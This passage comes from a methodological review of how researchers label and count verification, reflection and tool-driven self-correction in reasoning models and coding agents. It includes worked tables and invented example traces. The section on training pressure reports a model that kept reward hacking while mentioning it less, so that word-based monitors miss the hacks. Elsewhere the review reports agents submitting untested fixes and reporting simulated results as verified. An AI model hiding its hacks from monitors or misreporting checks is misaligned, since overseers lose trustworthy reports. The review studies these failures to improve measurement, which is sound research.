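| wrong | the same wrong answer | confirmatory |
| wrong | correct | corrective |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | neither |
| correct | wrong | neither |

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and mostly less than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

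A correct answer that a reflection leaves unchanged may have been checked carefully, so these figures don't mean that 90% of the reflections were empty. A model that is usually right the first time will produce mostly confirmatory reflections however well it checks. The share of wrong answers that later reasoning fixes is more informative. If 70% of first answers and 73% of final answers were correct, later reasoning would have fixed a net 3 of every 30 wrong answers, or 10%. That is still low, but it is higher than the "below 2%" figure, which divides by all reflections, including several in the same rollout that revisit an already correct answer.

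The method also starts counting reflections at the first candidate answer. If a model catches an error halfway through its first solution, the correction counts as part of the first try. The count of corrective reflections may therefore leave out some of the most useful checks.

Human reviewers checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 rollouts and judged 94% correct. This check did not measure how many candidates the extractor missed. If it missed a wrong first answer that the model later fixed, the correction would not appear in the data. The position of the first candidate was similar across two extractor models and two prompts, which makes large errors of this kind less likely, though the extractors could all miss the same candidates.

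*The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses a simpler rule that would be worse for this purpose. The rule splits a trace at blank lines or at words such as "Wait" and "But", then finds the earliest piece that contains the final answer. This takes little compute, but it can't show a correction because it searches only for the final answer. If a model first concluded 14 and later changed to 12, the rule would find only the 12. It could also match an unrelated 12 in an intermediate calculation.

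A model can change its answer after reflecting and still repeat the same mistake. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tests whether a model's attempt after reflection fails in the same category as its first attempt. When a reflection replaces one wrong answer with another, it would be useful to also record whether both errors fall in the same category.

Kang and colleagues also tested reflections as training data by cutting off correct solutions with many candidate answers at six different points, from after the first answer to after the sixth. They fine-tuned two models on each of the six sets, keeping the total at 28 million tokens. The models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and the reasoning after them for only 0.3.

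A model can learn to reflect more and become more accurate at the same time, even if its reflections fix almost nothing. If the rate of verification labels rises along with accuracy, that is therefore weak evidence that the checks are catching errors.

### Double-checks in 277,534 labeled steps

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the "Psyche" of Large Reasoning Models*, labeled individual steps instead of answers. Most of their traces came from DeepSeek-R1 working on math problems. They split the traces into steps at blank lines and assigned each step one or more of 17 categories in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection.

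People labeled 9,841 steps from 30 competition problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled another 267,693. To improve Gemini's prompt, the researchers had a language model compare Gemini's labels with the human ones and add tips for closer agreement. They repeated this over several rounds and kept the prompts that produced the closest match to the human labels. They used half of the human-labeled traces to refine the prompt and the other half to test it. Gemini's labels were identical to the human labels for nearly 60% of steps.

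That measure is strict because a step can have several labels and all of them must match, but it leaves a lot of disagreement. Chen, Yu and colleagues respond that their main findings hold in both the human-labeled and model-labeled data. This makes it less likely that Gemini's errors created the findings, although the human sample covers only 30 problems.

The category closest to verification is "self-monitoring evaluation", which covers reviewing the reasoning so far and looking for errors. Its definition doesn't require the model to recompute anything, so a check that the model only claims to have done can qualify. The researchers found that the models used this kind of reflection far more than other kinds, such as working out why an attempt had failed.

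In cases where a model had reached an answer and went back to check it, DeepSeek-R1 fixed five answers, all by correcting their format. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, fixed none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks largely repeated earlier steps.

The result depends more on whether the answers were correct before and after the check than on Gemini's labels, so the 60% agreement matters less here than it would for a curve of self-monitoring. But for most checks there was no wrong answer to correct, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.3% of one large problem set in the study and 87.0% of another. As with Kang and colleagues' results, the lack of changes shows that double-checks rarely corrected a wrong answer, but some of them may still have tested something.

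One trace shows a more useful check, in which DeepSeek-R1 tested an earlier result against the problem and found out why it was wrong. It had calculated the area of a triangle as 81 when it noticed that the problem gave 288 as the area of a part of the triangle. It realized that it had used coordinates from code for drawing the figure, which had a different scale, and started over. According to the paper, the models rarely work out why an attempt failed before beginning a new one.

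Both studies used math problems and models from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to newer models or to agents.

### Executed tests

When a model can run code, it can test a result instead of only writing about it. An executed test is better evidence than a written claim because the output comes from the interpreter, whereas a model can write "I tested this and it works" without running anything. A script can also confirm from the log that a tool call took place, so the annotator doesn't have to judge that. This doesn't establish whether the output caused a later revision.

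An executed test can still be empty. Suppose a model writes a function that should return the median of a list but forgets to sort the list first, so the function just returns the middle element. Here are three tests the model might run:

| Test | What the faulty function returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `median([3, 1, 2]) == median([3, 1, 2])` | 1 and 1 | passes |
| `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | 2 | passes |
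| `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` | 1 | fails |

Comparing the function with itself can expose a crash but almost never a wrong value. Testing it on a sorted list could catch some mistakes but not the missing sort. Only the test on an unsorted list with a known answer exposes that bug. All three are real tool calls, so a count of test runs would weight them equally. A test can also pass without checking the current code because it runs an old copy of the file, catches every error and prints "passed", or contains no assertions.

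For code repairs, researchers can often run a test on the code from before the repair to see whether the test could have failed. A good test of the fix fails on the old code and passes on the new code. If a test passes on both, it provides no evidence that the repair worked, though it may still help confirm that the change broke nothing else. Running the test on the old code requires keeping the files and the software environment, not just the text of the trace.

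Agents also sometimes recognize that they should test something and then don't. The failed repair that Gao and colleagues call "submit anyway, without verifying" is an example. The agent, SWE-agent, was working on an issue in Django, a framework for building websites. The annotator assigned these labels near the end of the trace:

| Text from the agent | Action | Leaf category |
|---|---|---|
| "The changes ... have been successfully applied" | Reasoning | conclude success from evidence |
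| "it would be prudent to test that the changes have the desired effect" | Evaluating | plan verification step |
| "since we cannot run a Django server ..." | Evaluating | recognize knowledge boundary |
| "Let's submit the changes" | Executing | terminate rollout with submission |

Two of the four labels belong to Evaluating, the action closest to verification, but the agent never tested the change. This passage would count twice in a curve of Evaluating labels. The leaf categories show what happened, but a separate yes-or-no label for "ran a test after the last edit" would be easier to apply, and a script could do much of that labeling from the log.

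Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for the Reflecting label in 32 SWE-agent traces. In the last three turns, just before submission, Reflecting made up 9.5% of labels in failed attempts and 2.8% in successful ones (a difference of 6.7 percentage points, 95% interval 1.2 to 12.2). Agents may simply reflect more when a task is going badly, but the result is a reason not to treat a rise in such labels as an improvement.

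### When training changes what the model mentions

Training itself can also make a model's statements differ from its conduct. The clearest published example concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that doesn't solve the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training put pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the data came from "an existing small training run, not part of any production model".

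During the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that it was hacking less.

The 61% measures how often the terms occurred, not how many hacks the model openly discussed. If there were 1,000 hacks at the start, and the 26% rise in associated features means there were 1,260 at the end, then unmentioned hacks would increase from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones would fall by about 10%, from 888 to about 801. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the terms for them. A count of terms would exaggerate the decline in open discussion and miss the rise in hacking.

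Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but the comparison is between only two runs, and the first was small.

A model can learn to leave out statements that training penalizes, and it could also learn to add statements about checking if training rewards careful-looking reasoning. This may have happened when Jin and colleagues added a bonus for each labeled behavior, since the labels became more common but the GAIA score did not improve. Rewarding only correct answers avoids this direct incentive. If the reward depends in any way on how the reasoning reads, researchers need a measure of checking that doesn't rely on the model's description of it, such as how many results it recomputes or how many tests it runs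 that could have failed.

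## When a model corrects itself after a tool call, can a label say the tool caused it?

A trace can show that a model revised its work after a tool call, but labeling the revision as tool-driven self-correction also claims that the tool's output caused it. The model may have reacted to the output, it may have doubted its work before the tool ran and revised it regardless of the result, or it may have rewritten its code for no visible reason. A script that counts code changes after tool calls can't distinguish these cases.

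### Three revisions in one trace

In this invented trace, a model has to find the probability that two fair dice add up to a prime number. The function `isprime` comes from sympy, a Python library.

| No. | Text | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `print(sum(isprime(a+b) for a in range(1,7) for b in range(1,7)) / 6)` | model (tool call) | none |
| 2 | `NameError: name 'isprime' is not defined` | interpreter | observation |
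| 3 | I have to import isprime. (Adds `from sympy import isprime` and runs the line again.) | model (with a tool call) | tool-driven self-correction |
| 4 | `2.5` | interpreter | observation |
| 5 | A probability can't be above 1. Two dice give 36 rolls, not 6. (Changes `/ 6` to `/ 36`.) | model (with a tool call) | tool-driven self-correction |
| 6 | `0.4166666666666667` | interpreter | observation |
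| 7 | I'll write this as two loops. (Replaces the one-line sum with nested loops.) | model (with a tool call) | unexplained revision |
| 8 | `0.4166666666666667` | interpreter | observation |
| 9 | The probability is 15/36, or 5/12. | model | none |

Segment 3 is the easy case. The error message names `isprime`, and the only change to the code is the line that imports it.

In segment 5, the program ran without an error, so a script that looks for exceptions would miss the correction. The evidence is in the text, where the model points out what is wrong with 2.5 and fixes exactly that problem by changing the denominator.

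Segment 7 also follows an observation, but 0.4167 is a plausible probability and the model gives no reason for the rewrite. The model doesn't compare the two outputs either, so the rewrite is weak evidence even of verification. This trace would have three self-corrections if we counted every code change after an output, but only one if we counted just the changes after exceptions.

Suppose the model had written in segment 1, "I'll divide by 6 for now and fix the denominator once this runs." The change in segment 5 would then have been planned before the interpreter returned anything. A vaguer remark, such as "I'm not sure about the 6", is harder to judge because the doubt and the output could both have contributed to the change.

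An annotator can handle these cases by answering three questions about each revision:

1. **What changed?** The annotator quotes the old and new versions. Code for a new part of the problem isn't a revision.
2. **What in the observation gives a reason for this particular change?** The annotator quotes that too. An error message about a missing import doesn't explain a new denominator.
3. **Had the model already announced the change?** If so, the label is "planned revision". A general doubt doesn't rule out a tool-driven correction, but it deserves a separate note.

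A revision counts as tool-driven if the observation gives a specific reason for it and the model hadn't already announced the change. If the observation gives no such reason, the label is "unexplained revision". The same rules work for error recovery in search agents, where the observation might be an empty page of results. A revision can be tool-driven without fixing the problem, because a model can respond to an error message and still misunderstand it.

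### What four studies counted

Four papers from 2025 describe self-correction or checking in models that solve problems with code. The `NameError` example described earlier comes from *ReTool* (Feng and colleagues, 2025). *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares its model's behavior with ReTool's. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 107 reasoning and planning tasks and tracks how often they used code to check an answer. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) applies reinforcement learning directly to base models and describes cross-checking between code and prose.

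| Paper | What it counted | Who or what supplied the labels | Evidence of correction after tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | amount, position and success of code; purpose of each snippet | text and execution records; Doubao-1.5-pro for purpose | one example |
| Xue and colleagues | share of correct responses with each of three patterns | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | a yes-or-no label for new code after buggy code |
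| Chen, Liu and colleagues | share of rollouts with code that checks an earlier answer | GPT-4o | one example, not counted |
| Li, Zou and Liu | share of responses with code; share of code that runs | text and execution records | two examples |

ReTool's single example meets the rules above, but the paper's statistics don't show how common such repairs were. During training, the number of correct programs on the test problems rose from about 1,000 to 5,000, and the code became nearly five times as long. The last program in a correct response almost always ran. None of these findings separates programs that worked the first time from programs that the model repaired.

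ToRL's statistics have the same limitation. The share of responses with code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 steps, and a growing share of that code ran without errors. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct, so self-correction could fall as more code runs without errors.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* that the code pass rate rose for about 100 steps and then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the model was revising its code more often, which is possible, but a model attempting harder programs would produce the same curve.

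One of ToRL's two examples is a clear repair after a `TypeError`. The other shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a correction. Twelve balls are numbered 1 to 12, and the model must work out which three one person took. It reasons in prose and arrives at 2, 10 and 13, then writes a program "to verify the solution". The program returns 3, 10 and 12, and the model adopts those numbers.

The new answer matches the output exactly, so the tool almost certainly supplied it. But there is no ball 13, and the model had already remarked that the numbers had to be "valid numbers from 2 to 12", so it may have doubted its old answer before it ran the program. A labeler could reasonably attribute the new answer to the tool without concluding that the tool showed the model its old answer was wrong.

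Chen, Liu and colleagues counted checks rather than corrections. They had GPT-4o read the current and preceding turns and judge whether the code tried to validate an earlier answer. The share of rollouts with such code increased substantially during reinforcement learning. This count can include checks that don't test anything and leaves out revisions that follow an error.

The paper's example contains both behaviors. The model has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and its first search program times out after 60 seconds. It switches to a more efficient search method, finds a solution, and writes a second program that confirms it. Only the confirmation counts toward the reported share, although the switch after the timeout is the tool-driven revision.

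GPT-4o had also written the 6,500 solutions used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The selection favored multi-turn solutions, especially those in which GPT-4o changed strategy or refined its code. The trained model may therefore check its work in a style that GPT-4o easily recognizes. This doesn't explain why the share kept rising during reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to repeat the labeling with a different model.

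In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026), a model evaluator kept only training conversations that showed planning, tool exploration and self-correction after errors. If the same evaluator then found more self-correction in the trained model, the increase would partly reflect the model learning to imitate what the evaluator accepts.

### Counting only correct responses

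Xue and colleagues come closest to measuring tool-driven self-correction. They used Claude-3.7-Sonnet to label responses from ReTool and SimpleTIR-32B, and compared only responses with a correct final answer.

| Pattern | ReTool | SimpleTIR-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive reasoning (separate programs for separate subproblems) | 18.9% | 46.5% |
| Cross-validation | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Error correction | 25.8% | 38.0% |

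The paper attributes the differences to training. ReTool first learned from example solutions, while SimpleTIR began reinforcement learning from a base model, which, according to the paper, preserves more varied reasoning.

The prompt defines these behaviors more loosely than their names suggest. A response counts as error correction if the model wrote "another code block when the previous code has some bugs", even if there was no error message or any sign that the model noticed the bug. Cross-validation includes self-verification in "code or text", so a response can count even if the model didn't use the tool to check its work. The annotator had to answer only yes or no, so readers have no quotations to inspect.

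One of the solutions printed in SimpleTIR would be hard to label with any prompt. The interpreter returned the areas of four triangles as long expressions full of nested square roots. The model wrote that they needed simplifying, changed the code and got a usable result. The output clearly led to the revision, but the areas weren't wrong, so a codebook has to specify whether a self-correction requires a mistake.

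Keeping only correct responses makes sense for describing successful solutions, but it causes problems when comparing two models, because each model's correct responses come from the problems it can solve, and harder problems may require more corrections. Suppose two models both correct errors in 20% of their correct responses to easy problems and 60% of their correct responses to hard ones. Each tries 100 easy and 100 hard problems. Both solve 90 easy ones, but the first solves 10 hard ones and the second solves 50. Among correct responses, the first model's error-correction rate is then 24% (24 of 100) and the second's is 34% (48 of 140), even though they behave identically on the problems they solve.

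This effect probably doesn't explain SimpleTIR's higher rate. ReTool scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while SimpleTIR scored 59.9%, and the two models were about equal on the 2025 AIME. If anything, ReTool's correct responses should include more of the hard problems.

The filter also removes failed attempts at correction. Bai and colleagues sampled 960 responses from their own model to 60 AIME problems, and 345 were correct. At least one program failed to run in 39.4% of the correct responses (about 136) and 64.0% of the incorrect ones (about 394). Keeping only correct responses would discard about three quarters of the cases in which the model had a failed program to respond to.

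Of the 136 correct responses that included a failed program, only about 17 ended with a program that ran. This estimate comes from the difference between the 65.5% of all correct responses in which the last program ran and the 60.6% in which every program ran. In the other 119, the last program failed and the model reached the right answer some other way, perhaps by reasoning in prose or from an earlier output. A correct answer after a failed program therefore isn't evidence that the model fixed the program, though Bai and colleagues may be right to suggest that error messages help the model by forcing it to reconsider.

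A better measure would divide the number of responses with a correction by the number with an error to correct. Suppose one model encounters an error in 76 of 100 responses and corrects it in 38, while another encounters an error in 26 of 100 and corrects it every time. The first model has the higher presence rate, 38% against 26%, but it corrects only half of the errors it encounters. Reports could show this difference by giving the number of failed programs, the number followed by a relevant change, and the number eventually fixed. An annotator would still need to identify errors that raise no exception, like the 2.5 in the dice trace.

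### What the annotator needs to see

To justify a label that says the tool caused the correction, the annotator needs the tool output exactly as the model received it. Li, Zou and Liu passed on only the last line of each error message, and SimpleTIR's interpreter cut off long outputs at 512 characters. An annotator given a fuller log may attribute the correction to a line that the model never received.

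The annotator also has to know that the tool produced the text. Xue and colleagues stop generation after each complete block of code because a model may otherwise invent the output. In most of ToRL's experiments, the system allowed one tool call per response and ignored further requests. The `TypeError` example shows outputs from two programs, so either it comes from a run with a higher limit or the interpreter didn't produce the second output. An annotator could tell which from the execution log, but not from the printed trace.

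A label that links a revision to a tool result should quote both. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) hand-labeled 14,000 pairs of trace components from 40 runs of each of three agents, including each tool result paired with the thought or action that followed. They used the label "informative" when the next action incorporated something from the result, such as a function name found through a search. Their label "follow-up" is weaker evidence of influence because it requires only that the next thought continue logically from the result.

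*TraceView* (2026) presents an interface for this kind of labeling. The interface shows a test result beside the agent's next thought and offers labels that include "informative", "no influence" and "misinterpretation". The "no influence" label lets the annotator reject a connection that the order of events suggests.

Scripts can supply the facts that don't require judgment. The exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, shows whether the program failed. Comparing the two versions of the code shows what changed. In the dice trace, these checks would find one failed program, one added import, one changed denominator and one rewrite that left the output unchanged.

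Matching text automatically is riskier. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small models repeat calls that have just failed, and in one of its environments the error message quotes the faulty line of code. If the model then writes the same line again, the new code will share many words with the error message even though the model corrected nothing. Comparing the new code with the old code avoids mistaking this overlap for a correction.

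Matching an answer to numbers in the tool output has similar problems. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) checked whether agents that ran chemistry simulations had seen the value behind their multiple-choice answer. Among correct numeric answers from Claude and GPT agents, the value had appeared in the tool output in 69% to 95% of runs. In most of the other runs, the agent had produced none of the listed values and picked the nearest option. So a correct answer after a tool call may not come from the tool.

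That study's automatic check also made mistakes. In five of the six disagreements found in a reliability test, it matched a number that belonged to a different step or solution. In the sixth, it missed a value the agent had seen only as a logarithm.

### Where the error entered

To label a correction, an annotator has to know what the error was, and the error may have occurred long before the observation that exposed it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each full run and finalized its labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for the cause of the error, and weighted kappa was at least 0.94 for its timing. Some of this agreement may be due to anchoring, because both people reviewed the model's draft.

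They marked three points in each run: the decisive error (median step 7), the step after which the agent never recovered (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). In one run, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, but the command failed without any message. The agent then built a website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23. An annotator who saw only the last two turns could label a response to that message but would miss the mistake that caused it.

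Agents also react to messages they have misread. One agent received `sudo: not found`, which means a program for running commands as an administrator wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and started building its solution in a different folder. The message clearly influenced the change, so "tool-driven" is a fair label, but the revision made things worse. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem. A count of tool-driven revisions could be high because an agent is stuck.

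Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that acting on errors is what separates the two groups. But some of the gap may come from the definition. A successful run never reaches the point of no return, so responses count throughout the run, whereas in failed runs they count only up to that point, at a median of step 12. The annotators also knew how each run ended, which may have influenced their labels.

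*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origins of errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude did all the labeling, with a separate instance for each run, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between these labels and human annotators. For 88 of the runs, it does compare the origins Claude identified with existing human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Claude's origin was earlier in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption, and later in 11.

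Some of that agreement could be chance, especially in short runs. In the shorter runs (median 9 steps), 66% of origins were within one step of the human label, but two steps picked at random from 9 would be that close about 31% of the time. In the longer runs (median 33 steps), 45% were within one step, compared with about 9% by chance. Agreement in the longer runs is therefore further above chance, although the real chance level is probably higher than these estimates because errors tend to occur early.

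Wang and colleagues' most useful idea for labeling self-correction is to record how the agent responded to evidence of its error. In 68 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it without changing course in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. A label that only requires the agent to mention the evidence would apply to the 19 runs as well as the 7. In one of the 19, the agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

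In 25 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software, rather than an agent, then printed the final answer. A script found these cases in the raw logs. Without such a check, an annotator could mistake the printed answer for the agent's last revision.

### Hiding or changing the observation

One way to find out whether an annotator model uses the observations is to hide them. Researchers could label revisions with the full trace visible, then replace every observation with a neutral marker and label the same revisions again. None of the studies above did this. In the closest test, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, a model had to identify failing runs without seeing how they ended. It identified at most 28.8% of them, which shows how much a judgment can depend on what the annotator sees.

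Suppose an annotator labels 200 revisions as tool-driven, and 170 of them keep the label when the tool outputs are hidden. Most of the labels are then based on the model's own words, such as "Oops" or "the error shows". These labels may still be right, because the model's words can reveal much about the hidden output, as "A probability can't be above 1" does in the dice trace.

Replacing the tool's output in the trace is a stricter test. If the trace shows 0.42 where the interpreter returned 2.5, the model's stated reason for revising no longer fits the output, and a careful annotator should withdraw the label. If the annotator keeps 150 of the 200 labels after replacements like this, it isn't checking the link between the output and the revision.

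Both tests concern the annotator. To find out whether the observation caused the revision, researchers have to change what the agent sees and let it continue. *Feedback That Backfires* keeps an action fixed and varies whether the observation reports failure, success or nothing. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) changes the patient records behind an agent's tool. The six models it tested retrieved the same information but differed in how well they used it, with the best scoring 0.273 on the altered cases and another scoring 0.050.

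For the dice problem, researchers could restart the model after segment 3, 100 times with the real output, 2.5, and 100 times with 0.42. If the model changed the denominator in 90 of the runs with 2.5 and 30 of the runs with 0.42, the implausible output would be responsible for at least 60 of the 90 changes. The other 30 might have happened anyway. This test requires the saved checkpoint and a copy of the tool's state at that moment, so it is practical for a sample of revisions but not for every rollout in a training run.

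## How does growing response length change behavior counts?

Behavior counts can rise just because the traces get longer, even if an annotator labels every passage correctly. A longer trace has more places where a behavior can occur, so it usually contains more instances and is more likely to contain at least one. It also gives the annotator more chances to apply a label by mistake.

### More text, more chances

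Suppose a trace has *n* segments and each one contains a behavior with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of instances is *np*. The behavior is absent from the trace only if all *n* segments lack it, so

presence rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of segments contain verification, it will appear in about 18% of traces with 20 segments and 87% of traces with 200. The average count per trace rises from 0.2 to 2, even though the model checks its work at the same rate per segment.

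The formula also works for false labels, with *p* as the chance that the annotator labels a segment that doesn't contain the behavior. A false-label rate of 0.5% looks harmless, but it gives these results:

| Segments per trace | Average false labels | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 63.3% |
| 330 | 1.65 | 80.9% |

The length in the last row is realistic. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) counted each non-empty line as a segment and found a median of 330 segments per solution for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME problems.

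If an annotator labels each segment with 99.5% specificity, the share of traces labeled as containing verification could rise from about 10% to 63% as traces grow from 20 to 200 segments, even if the model never verifies anything. Specificity per trace falls from 90.5% to 36.7% over the same range, so a reported specificity is hard to interpret without its unit. An annotator that reads the whole trace and gives one answer won't match these figures exactly, but a longer trace still gives it more text to misread.

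Conversely, selecting rollouts by behavior can favor long ones. This may be part of why the rollouts that Jin and colleagues chose for containing all four behaviors were longer than random ones.

### When behaviors come in bursts

Segments aren't independent. One failed check often leads to another, so instances tend to cluster. Suppose verification still makes up 1% of segments but always comes in groups of four. A group then starts at about 0.25% of segments, and the presence rate is about 5% for rollouts of 20 segments and 39% for rollouts of 200.

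Both rates are lower than the 18% and 87% found without clustering, but the increase is about eightfold instead of fivefold. Longer responses therefore still raise a presence curve when instances cluster. Clustering also makes average counts noisier. With groups of four, the standard error is about twice as large as for independent instances.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi looked for such clusters in 6,000 traces. They had Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, score each segment of its own traces for backtracking. They counted two successive backtracking events as part of the same burst if they began within 500 words of each other. For the 2024 problems, at moderate score thresholds, 70% to 73% of events in correct traces and 92% to 93% of events in wrong traces fell in bursts of two or more.

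Some of this clustering is probably chance, because 500 words is a wide window. If events occurred at random, once every 900 words on average, about 67% of them would have another event within 500 words before or after.

In the same data, presence rates provide little information about long traces. At those thresholds, 93% to 96% of correct traces and nearly all wrong ones contained at least one backtrack. But wrong traces averaged almost five bursts, compared with fewer than two for correct traces.

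### Dividing by length

To correct for length, researchers can report behavior density, the number of instances per 1,000 generated tokens. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports it for the fine-tuning run mentioned earlier, in which responses suddenly grew longer as accuracy fell. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 steps on about 20,000 long solutions to math problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The last two columns give the density for correct and incorrect traces, respectively.

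| Step | Accuracy | Average tokens | Backtracking | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 37.5% | 765 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.33 / 1.98 |
| 10 | 38.4% | 987 | 5.10 / 0.00 | 1.65 / 3.67 |
| 20 | 14.8% | 14,600 | 2.19 / 0.90 | 10.81 / 1.88 |
| 40 | 37.4% | 22,100 | 18.59 / 17.18 | 10.10 / 5.06 |
| 160 | 48.3% | 15,700 | 11.65 / 10.63 | 10.95 / 4.80 |
| 640 | 55.1% | 12,500 | 8.16 / 10.37 | 6.74 / 4.01 |

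Between the base model and step 20, verification density in incorrect traces barely changed (1.98 to 1.88), while average trace length grew 19-fold. If incorrect traces were about average in length, verifications per trace rose from about 1.5 to about 27. A plot of raw counts would therefore show a large rise in verification at step 20, the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy.

The paper calculated these densities by counting phrases from a fixed list instead of using an annotator model, so they measure how often words appear. "Check", "test case" and "time complexity" count as verification. A third category, strategy switching, includes "greedy" and "binary search", so just naming a standard algorithm can count as switching strategies.

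Only 115 traces were correct at step 20, compared with 275 at step 640, so the high verification density in those 115 may also partly reflect which problems the model could still solve.

From step 160 to step 640, verification density in correct traces fell from 10.95 to 6.74 while accuracy rose by almost seven points. Density can fall even when the model checks more. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains 4 checks. After training, the model writes 3,000 tokens with 9 checks and spends most of the added text on cases it used to skip. It makes more than twice as many checks per problem, but density falls from 4 to 3 checks per 1,000 tokens because the other useful work grew faster.

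Stopping early can inflate a model's share of correct steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step of 1,000 tool-using rollouts as correct, neutral or incorrect. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up on difficult tasks before it could make further mistakes.

Papers should also state how they average densities. If one trace has 1 check in 100 tokens and another has 10 in 10,000, averaging the two densities gives 5.5 checks per 1,000 tokens, while dividing all 11 checks by all 10,100 tokens gives 1.1. The first method gives short traces much more influence.

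### Shares of all labeled behaviors

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* reports each behavior as a share of all labeled behaviors, so it doesn't need token counts. As training shortened the responses, backtracking fell from over 30% of labels to just above 10%. The paper concludes that the model dropped unnecessary backtracking and kept its other reasoning behaviors.

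A behavior's share of all labels can fall while its count rises, if other labels increase faster. For example, a response with 2 backtracks among 5 labels has a share of 40%, and a longer one with 4 backtracks among 16 labels has a share of 25%. The share alone is therefore not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, because words such as "wait" and "recheck" also became rarer per token as responses initially got shorter.

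Another problem is that the annotator could invent labels. Besides the four named behaviors, the total included ten others, such as "Creative Analogies and Abstractions" and "Use of Multiple Mathematical Tools and Identities". Backtracking lost 20 points, while according to the paper, verification and enumeration stayed stable and subgoal setting rose only slightly. These loosely defined labels therefore probably gained much of what backtracking lost.

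### Matching and regression

Matching compares only traces of similar length. This can reverse a trend if length also depends on the difficulty of the problem, as in this invented example:

| Problems | Early length | Early presence rate | Late length | Late presence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 1,000 tokens | 20% | 2,000 tokens | 30% |
| hard | 2,000 tokens | 50% | 4,000 tokens | 70% |

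Verification becomes more common on both easy and hard problems, but matching solutions by length makes it appear to fall from 50% to 30%. This happens because the only length that occurs at both checkpoints is 2,000 tokens, so matching compares early solutions to hard problems with late solutions to easy ones. Matching by length within each problem avoids mixing easy and hard problems, but it may leave nothing to compare, as it would here.

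Regression uses all the traces. It estimates how a behavior varies with length and whether it still differs between checkpoints at a given length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used a similar regression to compare correct with incorrect answers, controlling for the logarithm of length, the model and the individual problem. After these adjustments, the density of self-correction didn't differ clearly between correct and incorrect answers in either of the two task sets it analyzed. Replacing correctness with the checkpoint would adapt the method to training curves.

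The result of correcting for length depends on how the measure is assumed to vary with length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tried three regression formulas and length matching on geometric measures of reasoning, such as directness and curvature. On coding problems, the difference between reasoning models and baselines remained after all four corrections, but its size depended on the correction for one of the two main measures. One statistic was still moderately correlated with length after the main regression. If response lengths early and late in training hardly overlap, as between steps 10 and 20 of the fine-tuning run, the regression must extrapolate, so the choice of formula matters more.

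Controlling for which problem a trace answers is useful however length is handled. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models and measured the share of characters spent reviewing earlier work. In the raw data for the hardest math problems, the relation between this share and accuracy was mixed. When they compared traces of the same question, most models were more accurate when they spent a smaller share on review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on math.

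### When the extra text is the checking

All these corrections treat length as a nuisance, but a model may write more because it checks more. Dividing by length then removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Suppose a solution takes 200 tokens and each check takes 100:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 8 | 18 |
| Total tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Checks per 1,000 tokens | 8 | 9 |

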